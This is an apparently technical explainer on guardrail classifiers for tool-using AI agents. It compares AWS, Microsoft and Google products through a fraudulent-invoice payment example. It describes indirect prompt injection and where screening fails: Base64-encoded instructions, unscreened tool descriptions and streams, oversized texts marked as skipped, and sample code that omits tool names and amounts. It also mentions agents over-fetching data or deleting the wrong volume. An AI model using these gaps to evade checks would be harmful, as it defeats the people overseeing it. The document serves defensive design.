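# Content-classifier guardrails for AI agents that take actions: what they detect and what they miss

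## How an agent acts, and what a guardrail classifier reads

A guardrail classifier is a model that takes text as input and returns a category, score or verdict, which a program uses to allow the text, mask part of it or block it. Cloud providers sell these classifiers as a service. Developers first used them with chatbots, where the harm was mostly in the text itself, such as insults, instructions for building a weapon or somebody's home address. Many companies now also run agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, so it can pay a supplier or delete a server. In an agent-level threat, the harm lies in an action or a sequence of actions, even if all the text the user sees is polite. Whether a classifier can catch such a threat depends first on which text it is given, which in turn depends on how the agent works.

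### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company gives an agent three tools. `pay(account, amount, memo)` sends money from the company's bank account, `query(sql)` runs an SQL query on its database, and `change(resource, action)` alters its cloud servers, networks and storage volumes (virtual hard disks). A clerk types a request to pay the invoice that Northgate Paper sent today.

A program called the harness then assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will read: the company's standing instructions, a definition of each tool and its arguments, and the clerk's message. As Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, the model then outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. Here the model needs to see the invoice first, so it outputs a call to `query`.

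Nothing has happened in the world yet. The model cannot run anything by itself, a point on which Anthropic's *How tool use works* is explicit: it only emits the request, and other software executes it. The harness sends the SQL to the database and gets back the text of the invoice. That text is the tool result. The harness appends the call and the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing, now longer, to the model again. This time the output is a second tool call:

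```
{"name": "pay",
 "arguments": {"account": "4471-0093", "amount": 48000, "memo": "Invoice 2207"}}
```

The harness executes this tool call too, and the bank's confirmation comes back as another tool result. A third model call then produces a sentence telling the clerk that the invoice is paid. Because that output contains no tool call, the turn ends.

The prompt grows as the agent works. Bolin notes that in Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls. When the prompt gets too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version of the conversation. A session is one continuous run on a task, including all its messages and tool calls.

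The customer's own harness usually runs the tools, but the model provider sometimes does. Anthropic executes web searches and some code on its own servers, and those calls usually reach the customer's program only after they have run. AWS's *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response* describes a similar mode, in which Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, invokes the tool itself.

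A company can also use a gateway, a proxy between the agent and its tools or models that can inspect and refuse each request. AWS sells one that connects agents to services such as Salesforce, Slack and Jira. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes as an open standard for linking AI tools to data sources. MCP's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's latest release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026).

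That release, of 28 July 2026, made two changes that matter to anyone building a gateway. First, each request now carries the tool's name in an HTTP header, so the gateway can act on it without opening the request body. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, also lets a tool's developer copy chosen arguments into headers. These headers suit authorization rules, which are fixed rules that allow or deny an action based on who asks, which tool the agent calls and with what arguments. Second, the release removed sessions from the protocol, so a request has no built-in record of earlier calls. A developer who wants continuity has to pass an identifier from call to call as an ordinary argument.

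The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but does not require applications to support this.

### Scores, categories and a threshold

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a good example of a guardrail classifier because Meta published how it works. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) describes a Llama 2 language model with seven billion parameters, trained further on examples that Meta's own specialists had labelled. Its input has four parts: a list of categories with a description of each, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply, the conversation itself, and the required format for the answer. The categories are violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and self-harm. The answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and an "unsafe" answer lists the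 violated categories on a second line. Because the model assigns a probability to each possible first word, the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score between 0 and 1.

Other classifiers return a separate score for each category. When Inan and colleagues made their comparison, OpenAI's moderation service gave a probability for each of eleven categories, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety gave a severity from 0 to 6 for each of four. To get a single score from several, they took the highest:

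s = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

The program around the classifier blocks the text if *s* is at or above a threshold *t*, and otherwise lets it through. It can also mask part of the text, which is most useful for personal data. For example, it can replace a card number with a placeholder and let the rest through.

Two rates measure how well the check works. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, so the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate cases it blocks. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-block rate. The figures in this table are hypothetical, but the pattern holds for any classifier whose scores for harmful and legitimate texts overlap.

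| Threshold | Recall | False-block rate | Wrong blocks per 10,000 legitimate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 2% | 200 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 9% | 900 |

If 10 harmful calls come with those 10,000 legitimate ones, a threshold of 0.5 stops about 9 of the harmful calls and wrongly blocks 200 legitimate ones, so roughly 4 in 100 blocks are correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches, on average, less than one more harmful call and adds 700 wrong blocks. Long agent turns make this worse. Even at a false-block rate of 0.5%, a turn of 200 legitimate calls has a 63% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors are independent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). They probably aren't fully independent, since similar calls tend to trigger the same check, but a false-block rate that would hardly bother a chatbot's users can still interrupt an agent often.

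Moving the threshold improves one rate only by worsening the other. Improving both requires a better classifier or more informative text. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) measured a related trade-off by having models sort an agent's proposed actions into execute, ask the user, or refuse. DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly about only 3.70% of the actions it should have executed, but it executed more than 57% of those it should have asked about.

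The categories limit what a classifier can find, whatever the threshold. Inan and colleagues compared the tools by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes recall and precision (the share of flagged cases that really are harmful) over all thresholds. A perfect classifier gets 1. On prompts about illegal weapons, Llama Guard got 0.798 and OpenAI's service got 0.035. Random scoring would get about 0.02, based on the share of such prompts in the data. OpenAI's service had no weapons category, so we can infer little from this score about the quality of its model. Llama Guard's score fell from 0.945 on prompts from its own test set to 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations labeled under a different definition of harm. A high score on a vendor's own test data is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work well on a company's payment requests.

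### Prompt injection and the two boundaries

In direct prompt injection, the user types text meant to override the developer's instructions. This was the case people had in mind until early 2023. Then Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker needs no access to the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent is likely to retrieve and read, such as a web page or an invoice. They demonstrated this on real systems, including Bing's GPT-4-powered chat.

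The attack works because the harness puts the clerk's request and the invoice into one sequence of text. The harness labels each part by origin, but the model may still follow an instruction in the wrong part. Greshake and colleagues write that such applications "blur the line between data and instructions". These attacks also have different victims. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) points out that they harm ordinary users, and lists the theft of private information and the spread of the malicious instructions to other content among the possible results. A classifier that is itself a language model is also somewhat exposed, and Inan and colleagues warn that an injected prompt might alter or bypass Llama Guard.

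Software can check this text at two places. At the model boundary, prompts go into the model, and messages and tool calls come out. Llama Guard's two tasks, judging the user's message and judging the assistant's reply, happen there. At the tool boundary, arguments go to a tool and results come back. The clerk's request and the final answer cross only the model boundary. The invoice crosses the tool boundary as the result of `query`, then the model boundary as part of the next prompt. The payment crosses both in the other direction.

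So the same words may pass two checkpoints, with different context at each. At the model boundary, a check can see the whole conversation, because the harness sends it with every model call, but one doctored line may sit among hundreds of harmless tool results. At the tool boundary, for instance in a gateway, the check gets a short text and the exact arguments on which the tool will act, but it may never get the clerk's request. Unless somebody gives it a memory of the session, this check is also stateless, which means it judges only the text in the current request and keeps nothing from earlier ones.

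### Three tools, six calls

Each of the company's tools has ordinary uses and ruinous ones:

| Tool | Legitimate call | Harmful call |
|---|---|---|
| `pay` | `pay("4471-0093", 48000, "Invoice 2207")` | `pay("8820-5516", 48000, "Invoice 2207")` |
| `query` | `query("SELECT body FROM invoices WHERE id = 2207")` | `query("SELECT * FROM customers")` |
| `change` | `change("vol-0412", "delete")` | `change("vol-0421", "delete")` |

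In the first row, the company owes Northgate Paper 48,000, and account 4471-0093 is Northgate's. The other account belongs to a fraudster who replaced the invoice's bank details with his own. He may have added a hidden instruction to the agent, or he may have changed only the account number, an old fraud that also works on human clerks.

The harmful query returns every customer record in the database, when the task required only the text of one invoice. An injected instruction could cause this, or the model could fetch far more than it needs without one.

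The error in the last row can happen without an attacker. Volume `vol-0412` is left over from a test that ended weeks ago, and deleting it saves money. But an agent that confuses it with `vol-0421` will issue a well-formed call that deletes the company's live production database.

### From chat to agents

Content classifiers were used on online comments and chatbots before they were applied to agents. Google's Jigsaw unit built the Perspective API, which dates from 2017, to score how hurtful online comments were likely to seem, and OpenAI and Microsoft later offered their own moderation services. Inan and colleagues argued in 2023 that such tools made poor guardrails for chatbots, partly because they did not distinguish a user's request from an assistant's answer, and offered Llama Guard as a replacement. Llama Guard was designed to detect harmful conversation, and none of its six categories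 covers indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues had described ten months earlier. According to Chen and colleagues, ShieldGemma (2024) was still built for chat, while GuardAgent (2024) turned a user's policies into executable checks on an agent's actions, and ShieldAgent (2025) reasoned over rules that it extracted from policy documents. Commercial products also began to cover agents' actions. On 17 June 2026, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) that its guardrails could check the inputs of every call that goes through its agent gateway and the outputs of every authorized action for prompt injection and exposed sensitive data, among other things. These checks are part of the same policy feature as AWS's authorization rules for agents.

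## What AWS, Microsoft and Google sell for agents

AWS, Microsoft and Google each built a guardrail for prompts and replies and later extended it to tool calls. AWS mainly offers checks that developers call from their own code. Microsoft builds the checks into its agent service, and Google puts them on the network path between an agent and the systems it contacts. All three release many features in preview, for customers to test, before making them generally available, or ready for production. Several of the features for agents are still in preview.

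### AWS: Bedrock Guardrails

Bedrock Guardrails has six kinds of filter, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The content filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, and the customer sets a strength for each. Denied topics are subjects the customer describes, such as illegal investment advice at a bank. Word filters match exact words and phrases, such as a competitor's name. The sensitive information filter uses a probabilistic detector to find personal data, and customers can add their own patterns. It either blocks the text or masks the data. Contextual grounding compares a model's answer with a source document and the user's question. Automated Reasoning checks an answer against logical rules.

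Bedrock derives those rules from a document that the customer uploads, such as an HR guideline. Automated Reasoning and contextual grounding are both meant to catch invented facts in answers, so they matter less for an agent whose output is a payment. The Standard tier of the content and topic filters is more relevant to agents because it also detects harmful content inside code, including comments, variable names and string literals. Many tool calls contain code. For example, the argument of `query` is an SQL statement.

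It is harder to establish how well the filters work. AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, claims that they block "up to 88%" of harmful text and image content and that Automated Reasoning identifies correct answers with up to 99% accuracy. These are marketing figures, and "up to" makes each a best case. The page doesn't give the rate at which the filters block harmless content, and the 88% figure is nearly impossible to interpret without it. Neither figure measures performance on tool calls.

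The simplest way to use a Bedrock guardrail is to name it in the request to a model. Bedrock then evaluates the prompt and the model's completion, but not its reasoning blocks. If the agent decides in its reasoning to delete the wrong volume before it calls `change`, the filters do not check that reasoning. AWS also lets developers restrict the check to tagged parts of the prompt, and suggests that a conversational application may need to evaluate only the user's message, without the system instructions, search results and conversation history. That is sensible for a chatbot, where the user is the likely attacker, but in an agent the same setting would leave the invoice, where an indirect injection would arrive, unchecked.

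To check text elsewhere in the loop, a developer can call the ApplyGuardrail API, which runs a guardrail without invoking any model. For example, the developer could send the invoice to ApplyGuardrail after `query` returns it and before the model reads it. According to AWS's *apply_guardrail*, the request contains the guardrail's identifier and version, the content to check, and a source field set to INPUT or OUTPUT. The field has no separate value for tool calls or tool results, so the developer has to choose between the two. Because the API doesn't depend on Bedrock's models, it also works for agents that run on OpenAI's or Google's. thenote.app's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* summarizes a design published by AWS that has three checkpoints around an agent's tool calls.

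ApplyGuardrail still requires a guardrail resource, a saved configuration that somebody has to create, version and maintain. This is awkward for agents, because different steps need different checks. The company in the running example might want to look for prompt injection in everything that `query` returns, and for personal data in everything that goes to an outside service. On 16 June 2026, AWS introduced a second API for this purpose, InvokeGuardrailChecks, in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). It needs no resource: the developer lists the desired checks in each request. Following the format in AWS's *Using the API*, a check of the invoice for injected instructions might look like this:

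```
{"messages": [{"role": "user",
               "content": [{"text": "Northgate Paper, invoice 2207 ..."}]}],
 "checks": {"promptAttack":
             {"categories": [{"category": "PROMPT_INJECTION"}]}}}
```

The API checks for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal data. It splits prompt attacks into jailbreaks (attempts to get the model to drop its safety rules), prompt injection, and prompt leakage (attempts to extract the developer's instructions). It does not support denied topics, word filters, grounding checks or Automated Reasoning, so a company that relies on them still needs an ordinary guardrail. The request also has no session field, so if the check needs to take earlier steps into account, the developer's code has to store those messages and resend them.

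Each check returns a score from 0 to 1. For personal data, the score is the model's confidence that it found, say, a phone number, and it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 therefore give identical results, and developers have only a few distinct thresholds for trading recall against false blocks. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, explains that the score for harmful content measures how severe the content is, not how certain the model is, so a severity of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance of harm.

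InvokeGuardrailChecks returns scores but doesn't block or mask anything. The developer's code decides whether to block, pass, retry or log. For personal data, the API also returns the character positions of each match so the code can mask it. This suits a team that wants to treat a suspicious `query` result differently from a suspicious `pay` call. But if the code ignores the score, or nobody wrote a check for that step, the payment goes through.

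AWS announced that the API is available in seven regions across the United States, Europe and the Asia-Pacific, and did not label it a preview. Customers who use AWS's agent gateway don't have to write code to use the API, because AWS also runs guardrails in the gateway through AgentCore policy.

### Microsoft: Foundry guardrails

Microsoft Foundry is a platform for building and hosting AI applications. A guardrail in Foundry is a named collection of controls, and Microsoft defines a control by the risk to detect, the points at which to scan for it and the action to take. It offers four of these intervention points, which match the steps of the Northgate payment closely:

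| Intervention point | What Foundry scans | In the Northgate payment |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The prompt sent to the agent | The clerk's request |
| Tool call | The action and data that the agent proposes to send to a tool | The account, amount and memo for `pay` |
| Tool response | What the tool returns to the agent | The text of the invoice from `query` |
| Output | The final completion for the user | The sentence telling the clerk that the invoice is paid |

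An administrator can set up Microsoft's guardrails in a web portal without writing code around the tools, which is their main practical advantage over AWS's two APIs. The guardrails cover only agents developed in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, not other agents that a company registers in Foundry's control plane.

The classifiers come from Azure AI Content Safety, the moderation service that Inan and colleagues compared with Llama Guard in 2023. For agents, they cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, two kinds of prompt attack, protected material (copyrighted text and code), personal data and task adherence. Groundedness and spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, are available for models but not for agents. If an administrator adds either control to an agent's guardrail, it has no effect on the agent but still works on any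 model with the same guardrail.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields consists of two prompt-attack detectors, one for attacks in the user's message and one for indirect attacks in documents. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, when a developer calls a model directly, the harmful-content and user-attack checks run on the latest user message, not the whole conversation. The indirect-attack check runs on text that the developer has wrapped in document tags and escaped so that the safety system can parse it. A company that runs its own harness on a Foundry model therefore has to tag the invoice as a document. If its developers paste it into the prompt as plain text, they do not get the documented protection against indirect injection, even with the control switched on.

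Microsoft lists task adherence as a preview control for both models and agents. Judging by the name, this control checks whether the agent is still doing the job it was given, while the others on the list detect properties of a text, such as violence or a hidden instruction.

For the four harmful-content categories, Foundry reports a severity of safe, low, medium or high, and whether it filtered the text. For prompt attacks, it reports only whether it detected one and whether it filtered the attack. So an administrator can tune the violence filter but has no comparable setting for indirect attacks, which are the bigger worry with an agent. For personal data, Foundry also reports whether it redacted anything.

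Even Foundry's severity setting is easy to get wrong. At "Low", it flags content of low severity and above, and at "High" it flags only the most severe content. Yet Microsoft calls Low the "least restrictive" setting and High the "most restrictive". If the described behavior is right, these labels are backwards, and an administrator who picks High for safety would get the weakest filter.

A more serious limitation is that when a Foundry control on an agent finds a match, it can only annotate and block the text. On a model, the control can also be set to annotate alone, which records the finding and lets the text through. A company therefore cannot run the new controls silently on a live agent, count the false positives and then decide whether to enforce them. Microsoft advises testing on a non-production agent. This helps, but it covers only the invoices and queries that the testers think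 of.

The checks also add about 50 to 100 milliseconds per intervention point. This is barely noticeable in a chat, but in a turn with 200 tool calls, scanning every call and response adds 400 checks, or 20 to 40 seconds if they run one after another. For busy systems, Microsoft recommends starting with only the essential controls.

In Microsoft Foundry, an agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its model. Once an administrator assigns a guardrail to the agent, it completely replaces the model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks user input and output for violence but has no violence control for tool calls or tool responses, so Foundry does not scan those for violence. Similarly, if the agent's new guardrail has no control for indirect prompt injection, the agent loses that protection even if the model's guardrail had it. Most customers cannot delete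 the controls for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm on inputs and outputs, but these mandatory controls were designed for chat.

As of June 2026, Microsoft labeled agent guardrails as preview and also gave that label to the tool-call and tool-response points. If harmful content gets through a tool call, Microsoft advises users to check that the guardrail has controls at these points and that the project has the preview features enabled.

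### Google: Model Armor

Google's classifier service, Model Armor, dates from February 2025. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, plus a mandatory filter for child sexual abuse material. Other filters detect prompt injection and jailbreaks, sensitive data and malicious URLs.

The sensitive-data filter is a sensible check for a chatbot but can suit an agent badly. In its basic configuration, it looks for credit card numbers, financial account numbers, US social security and taxpayer numbers, and Google Cloud credentials. A payment agent sends an account number in every legitimate call to `pay`, so a filter that recognizes the number would match legitimate payments as readily as fraudulent ones. The advanced configuration can mask the number, but then the bank can't make the payment. The filter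 makes more sense on the agent's web searches, which shouldn't contain account numbers.

Google's thresholds are based on how confident the classifier is that content is a violation, while Microsoft's content filters use severity levels. "High" flags only near-certain violations, "Low and above" flags anything with a slight sign of a violation, and "Medium and above" falls between them. For prompt injection, Google Cloud suggests starting at Medium and moving to High if there are too many false positives. Moving to High means fewer interruptions but more missed attacks. Google publishes no recall or false-block rate alongside these levels, only labels such as "very low" and "moderate" for the risk of false positives.

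Customers can choose "inspect only", which logs a violation and lets the traffic continue, or "inspect and block", which stops it. Google recommends starting with "inspect only" to learn what share of real traffic would be blocked. Foundry's agent guardrails do not allow this. If a developer calls Model Armor directly through its REST API, the service only detects violations and the developer's code has to act on the result, similar to AWS's InvokeGuardrailChecks.

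Google publishes specific length limits for Model Armor and has raised them quickly. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, all filters supported up to 2,000 tokens in May 2025 (a token is about four characters). The limit for the prompt-injection filter rose to 10,000 tokens that July, and since 25 August 2026 the limit for both that filter and the harmful-content filters has been 65,536. Google Cloud sets the limit for sensitive data at about 130,000 tokens of English text, checks only the first 256 URLs, and skips files over 4 MB.

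The filter's limit of 65,536 tokens is enough for most single tool results but may be too low for a long agent session. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, the Gemini 4 models released in November 2026 handle up to 1,048,576 tokens of input and output together, which is sixteen times the filter's limit. When a text is too long and the filter has found nothing, Model Armor reports the check as skipped rather than as no match. An application that blocks only on a match will then let through text that the filter hasn't fully checked. Google removes the limit for real-time streaming, a mode generally available since July 2026 in which the developer sends text in chunks.

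Google Cloud lists two more limitations of Model Armor that matter for agents. Model Armor inspects each prompt and response as a single turn and keeps no conversation history. It also does not decode Base64, hexadecimal or similar encodings, so an attacker could hide an instruction in Base64, which the model can often decode.

Google sells a proxy, Agent Gateway, that lets a company screen its agents' traffic with Model Armor. The gateway screens clients' requests to the agent and the agent's replies. It also screens what the agent sends to tools, models and other agents, and what they send back. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, when an agent makes an outgoing call, the gateway first checks whether the agent may contact the destination, and only then passes the content to Model Armor.

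The gateway screens less than this description suggests. Google Cloud publishes a list of supported payloads, and lets the rest through without screening:

| Traffic leaving the agent | Model Armor screens | Passes unscreened |
|---|---|---|
| To tools, over MCP | Tool calls and their results, prompts fetched from a server, errors from a tool's execution | Lists of available tools, resources, notifications, streamed traffic, protocol errors |
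| To other agents, over version 1 of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) | Ordinary messages and the "cards" on which agents describe themselves | Streamed messages, task queries, older versions of the protocol |
| To models, in OpenAI's API format | Non-streamed requests and responses of the listed types | Streamed variants and anything else not on the list |

Model Armor does not screen the lists of tools that supply the tool definitions in the agent's prompt, so a malicious server could hide an instruction in a tool's description. The gateway integration also does not support prompts or responses that contain files such as PDFs. If Northgate sends its invoice as a PDF and the agent receives the file itself, the developer has to call the REST API separately to screen it. For incoming traffic, the integration supports only agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit and run on its Agent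 Runtime.

The gateway integration entered preview on 22 April 2026 and became generally available on 24 June, according to Google's release notes. A Google Cloud overview of integrations still labels it a preview, but the dated release notes are probably more reliable. In November 2026, Google extended the gateway itself to agents on its Kubernetes service, in preview, and to agents on other clouds, in a limited preview that customers must apply to join.

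A second integration covers the MCP servers that Google operates for its own cloud services. The customer uses a "floor setting", a minimum set of filters for a whole project, and Google Cloud applies it to calls and results on the servers it supports. It does not filter calls to unsupported servers. If Model Armor does not operate in the jurisdiction where the customer uses a supported server, Google Cloud sends calls to some servers to another jurisdiction for screening, which may be a problem for a company that restricts where its data can go. It keeps calls to other supported servers in the same jurisdiction, and it warned in an earlier version of its list of supported servers that such calls could skip Model Armor with no error or log entry. Google announced this integration as a preview in December 2025, and its Model Armor release notes up to late October 2026 contain no entry announcing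 general availability.

Since May 2026, Google has offered several filter versions, and templates set to "Stable" upgrade automatically. In most regions, they moved to version 3 on 18 September 2026. Google Cloud says version 3's injection detector is a new model that significantly reduces false positives and improves detection, but again gives no figures. A company that measured its false-block rate before the upgrade would have to measure it again. It can choose a fixed version instead, but versions 1 and 2 retire on 17 December 2026 in most regions.

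Google sells a separate product, called semantic governance, that checks whether an action makes sense. It also works through Agent Gateway. When a model proposes a tool call, the gateway intercepts the response before it reaches the agent and sends the proposed call, the chat history and the customer's rules to a policy engine. A language model in that engine performs two checks. It first compares the call with what the user asked for. In Google's example, a user asks for a summary of his calendar, the agent then receives a direction to send an email, and the engine rejects the email. The model also compares the call with rules that administrators write in ordinary English, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75. If either check fails, the engine removes the tool call from the response and returns a written reason that the agent can pass on to the user.

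Administrators can switch off the comparison with the user's request and keep only their own rules. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the agent must call its model through a supported provider and without streaming. A company can use both semantic governance and Model Armor on outgoing calls, but must choose one of them on the client side of the gateway.

### Comparing the products

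| | AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft Foundry guardrails | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Harmful content, prompt attacks, personal data, denied topics and words, ungrounded answers | Harmful content, prompt attacks, personal data, protected material, departures from the task | Harmful content, prompt attacks, sensitive data, malicious URLs |
| Where it runs | On model calls, anywhere the developer's code calls it, and in AWS's agent gateway | At four points in agents built in Foundry Agent Service | Anywhere the developer's code calls it, in Agent Gateway, and on supported Google MCP servers |
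| What it returns | With InvokeGuardrailChecks, a severity or confidence from 0 to 1 | A severity level, or detected / not detected | Match, no match or skipped, against a chosen confidence level |
| What it can do | Detect, mask or block, depending on the API | For agents, annotate and block | Detect only, or block; mask sensitive data |
| Status of agent features | Available since June 2026 | Preview, as of June 2026 | Generally available in Agent Gateway; preview on MCP servers |
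| Compares a tool call with the user's task | No | Apparently, through task adherence | No, but Google's semantic governance does |

Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor classify only the content of a tool call. AWS's grounding check compares a text with the user's question, but AWS designed it for answers, and InvokeGuardrailChecks does not offer it. Only Microsoft's task-adherence control and Google's semantic governance are designed to check whether a call fits the task. The harmful query in the running example, `SELECT * FROM customers`, contains no insult, injected instruction or personal data, because the customers' details appear only in the result. A check can identify the query as wrong only if it also has the clerk's request to pay one invoice.

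## The case for screening text at every tool call

A check that isn't given the clerk's request can still catch many problems, because much of what goes wrong with an agent passes through its tool calls as text. A tool result may contain an attacker's hidden instruction, or the arguments of a call may leak a password or a customer's home address. AWS recommends, with good reason, running a classifier on both the results and the arguments.

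The main advantage of a classifier is that it can judge text nobody anticipated, so it needs no list of permitted actions. The author of an authorization rule must decide in advance which calls are acceptable. That is feasible for `change`, which takes a resource and one of a few actions, but much harder for a payment memo, an email body or a web search, where the number of acceptable texts is practically unlimited. A rule can limit a memo to 140 characters, but it can't detect whether those characters describe a customer's illness. Nobody can list in advance what a supplier's invoice or a web page may contain, either.

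Screening at every tool call is also easy to add. A company may have dozens of tools, written by different teams or bought from outside, and rewriting them all would take months. A classifier sits between the harness and the tools, so the tools don't have to change.

A classifier can also prevent a harmful action without recognizing the action itself. A payment to a fraudster looks like any other payment, but if an instruction hidden in an invoice would have caused it, withholding the invoice from the agent prevents the payment.

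AWS also argues for different checks at different steps, because an agent often runs dozens of steps for one request. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, a developer can call the API right before a tool runs or right after it returns, and can send a borderline case to a human reviewer instead of blocking it.

### What a guardrail on the model leaves open

AWS's three-checkpoint design comes from Stephan Traub, a security consultant at the company, who described it on the AWS Security Blog. He starts from four gaps that remain when a company checks only what enters and leaves the model:

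- Nothing checks a tool call's arguments between the model's decision and the tool's execution, so personal data in an argument goes straight to the tool.
- Content from tools and outside services can influence the agent before a model-level guardrail has evaluated it.
- The agent may treat inaccurate or misleading content as authoritative and give skewed advice, for instance on a loan or a medical question.
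- Where several agents work together, one can pass on content that violates the company's policy, because the guardrail on each agent's model does not inspect what moves between them through tools.

The claim about outside content needs qualification, because the harness sends every tool result to the model in the next prompt, where a guardrail on the model could check it. Whether it does depends on the configuration. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, developers who call a model through InvokeModel or its streaming version must tag the user's input. Without tags, Bedrock does not filter prompt attacks, even if the filter is switched on.

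Extra checkpoints probably don't solve the harder problem of misleading content. A false statement about a borrower's income contains no hate, personal data or injected instruction, so these filters miss it wherever the company puts them.

### The three checkpoints

Traub builds his checks with the Strands Agents SDK, a software kit for writing agents. The SDK runs a developer's own functions, called hooks, at fixed points in the agent's loop. Each of Traub's hooks sends text to ApplyGuardrail and acts on the result.

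The inbound check runs before the model or any tool. Traub intends it to cover the user's message and data from other agents, MCP servers and document searches. If the guardrail intervenes, the hook replaces the message with a notice that the request was blocked, so the model never reads the original.

The argument check comes next, after the model outputs a tool call and before the harness executes it. The hook can cancel the call at this point, before it has any effect. Traub suggests keeping this check light. It could use a guardrail configured for the particular tool, or only local checks such as a regular expression (a pattern the text must match) or a schema (a fixed description of the arguments and their types).

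The result check runs after the tool returns a result and before the model reads it. If the guardrail intervenes, the hook replaces the result with an error message. Traub considers this check most necessary for tools that fetch outside content, such as web search.

A developer attaches the hooks when creating the agent, without changing the tools, and a company can share the same code among all its Strands agents. The company can also give each tool its own guardrail. In Traub's code, each set of hooks then has a list of tool names and skips the argument and result checks for any tool not on it. So if the company sets up guardrails for `query` and `pay` and later adds a `change` tool, the arguments and results of `change` go unchecked until somebody adds it to a list.

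### The Northgate payment with all three checks

Suppose the company puts these checks around its payment agent and they work as Traub intends. The clerk's request passes the inbound check, and the query for invoice 2207 passes the argument check. The database then returns the invoice, and the outcome depends on how the fraudster changed it.

If the attacker added a line telling the agent to send the customer table to an outside address, the text contains an instruction that the result check can detect, depending on the classifier's recall. If he only replaced Northgate's account number with his own, the text is an ordinary invoice with an ordinary account number, and a prompt-attack filter can't do much about the change. AWS's guidance on threats to agents makes a similar distinction between prompt injection, in which an attacker conceals instructions in data that looks harmless, and data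 poisoning, in which he subtly alters the data itself.

The harmful query, `SELECT * FROM customers`, is well-formed SQL and passes the argument check. But its result contains thousands of names and phone numbers, which a personal-data filter can recognize before the model reads them. Although the database has already run the query by then, the records have only reached the harness. The same filter would stop a legitimate lookup of one customer's phone number, so the company still has to decide which tools may return personal data.

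A tool call's arguments can also carry a secret. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent pay the fraudster a small amount and put the database password in the memo, where he can read it on his bank statement. The argument check can catch this before the money moves if the guardrail has a filter or pattern for such passwords. This is probably the best example of what a classifier adds to an authorization rule, which could allow the payment because the amount is small and a memo is a normal part of a payment.

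The call that deletes the production database, `change("vol-0421", "delete")`, looks ordinary because it contains only a volume's name and a command that the agent has good reasons to use. The result check screens only the confirmation, which arrives after the volume is gone.

The timing of a check matters as much as what it detects. Checking the result is early enough for a tool that only reads data. But `pay` and `change` have effects that are hard to reverse, so the last chance to stop a harmful call is to check its arguments before it runs. Those arguments are often the shortest and least revealing text in the turn.

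### What the sample code sends to the guardrail

The code that Traub supplies is narrower than his design. For the argument check, it goes through the arguments one at a time and sends each to the guardrail separately, but only if it is a string. It uses the tool's name to decide whether to run the check and never sends the name itself. With the three harmful calls from the running example, the guardrail would receive the following:

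| Tool call | Texts sent, each in its own request | Not sent |
|---|---|---|
| `pay("8820-5516", 48000, "Invoice 2207")` | `8820-5516` and `Invoice 2207` | The tool's name and the amount |
| `query("SELECT * FROM customers")` | `SELECT * FROM customers` | The tool's name |
| `change("vol-0421", "delete")` | `vol-0421` and `delete` | The tool's name |

The guardrail receives the word "delete" but not what the agent would delete. The code skips numbers, so payments of 48,000 and 48 million produce identical checks. It also skips lists and nested objects, so if `pay` took all its details in a single `payment` object, the guardrail would receive nothing. An attacker could also split a secret between two arguments that each look harmless.

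This is sample code, and nothing in the service forces a developer to work this way. The request format in AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* has no field for a tool's name, but the content can be any text, so the developer can serialize the whole call, that is, turn it into a single string. Inside the hook, it takes a few lines:

```
call = json.dumps({"tool": event.tool_use["name"],
                   "arguments": event.tool_use["input"]})
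if not self._check(call):
    event.cancel_tool = "A guardrail blocked this call."
```

For the fraudulent payment, the guardrail would then receive:

```
{"tool": "pay", "arguments": {"account": "8820-5516",
 "amount": 48000, "memo": "Invoice 2207"}}
```

The classifier's input now includes the tool, the amount and the names of the arguments. Microsoft seems to do something similar in Foundry, where the tool-call check covers the proposed action as well as the data.

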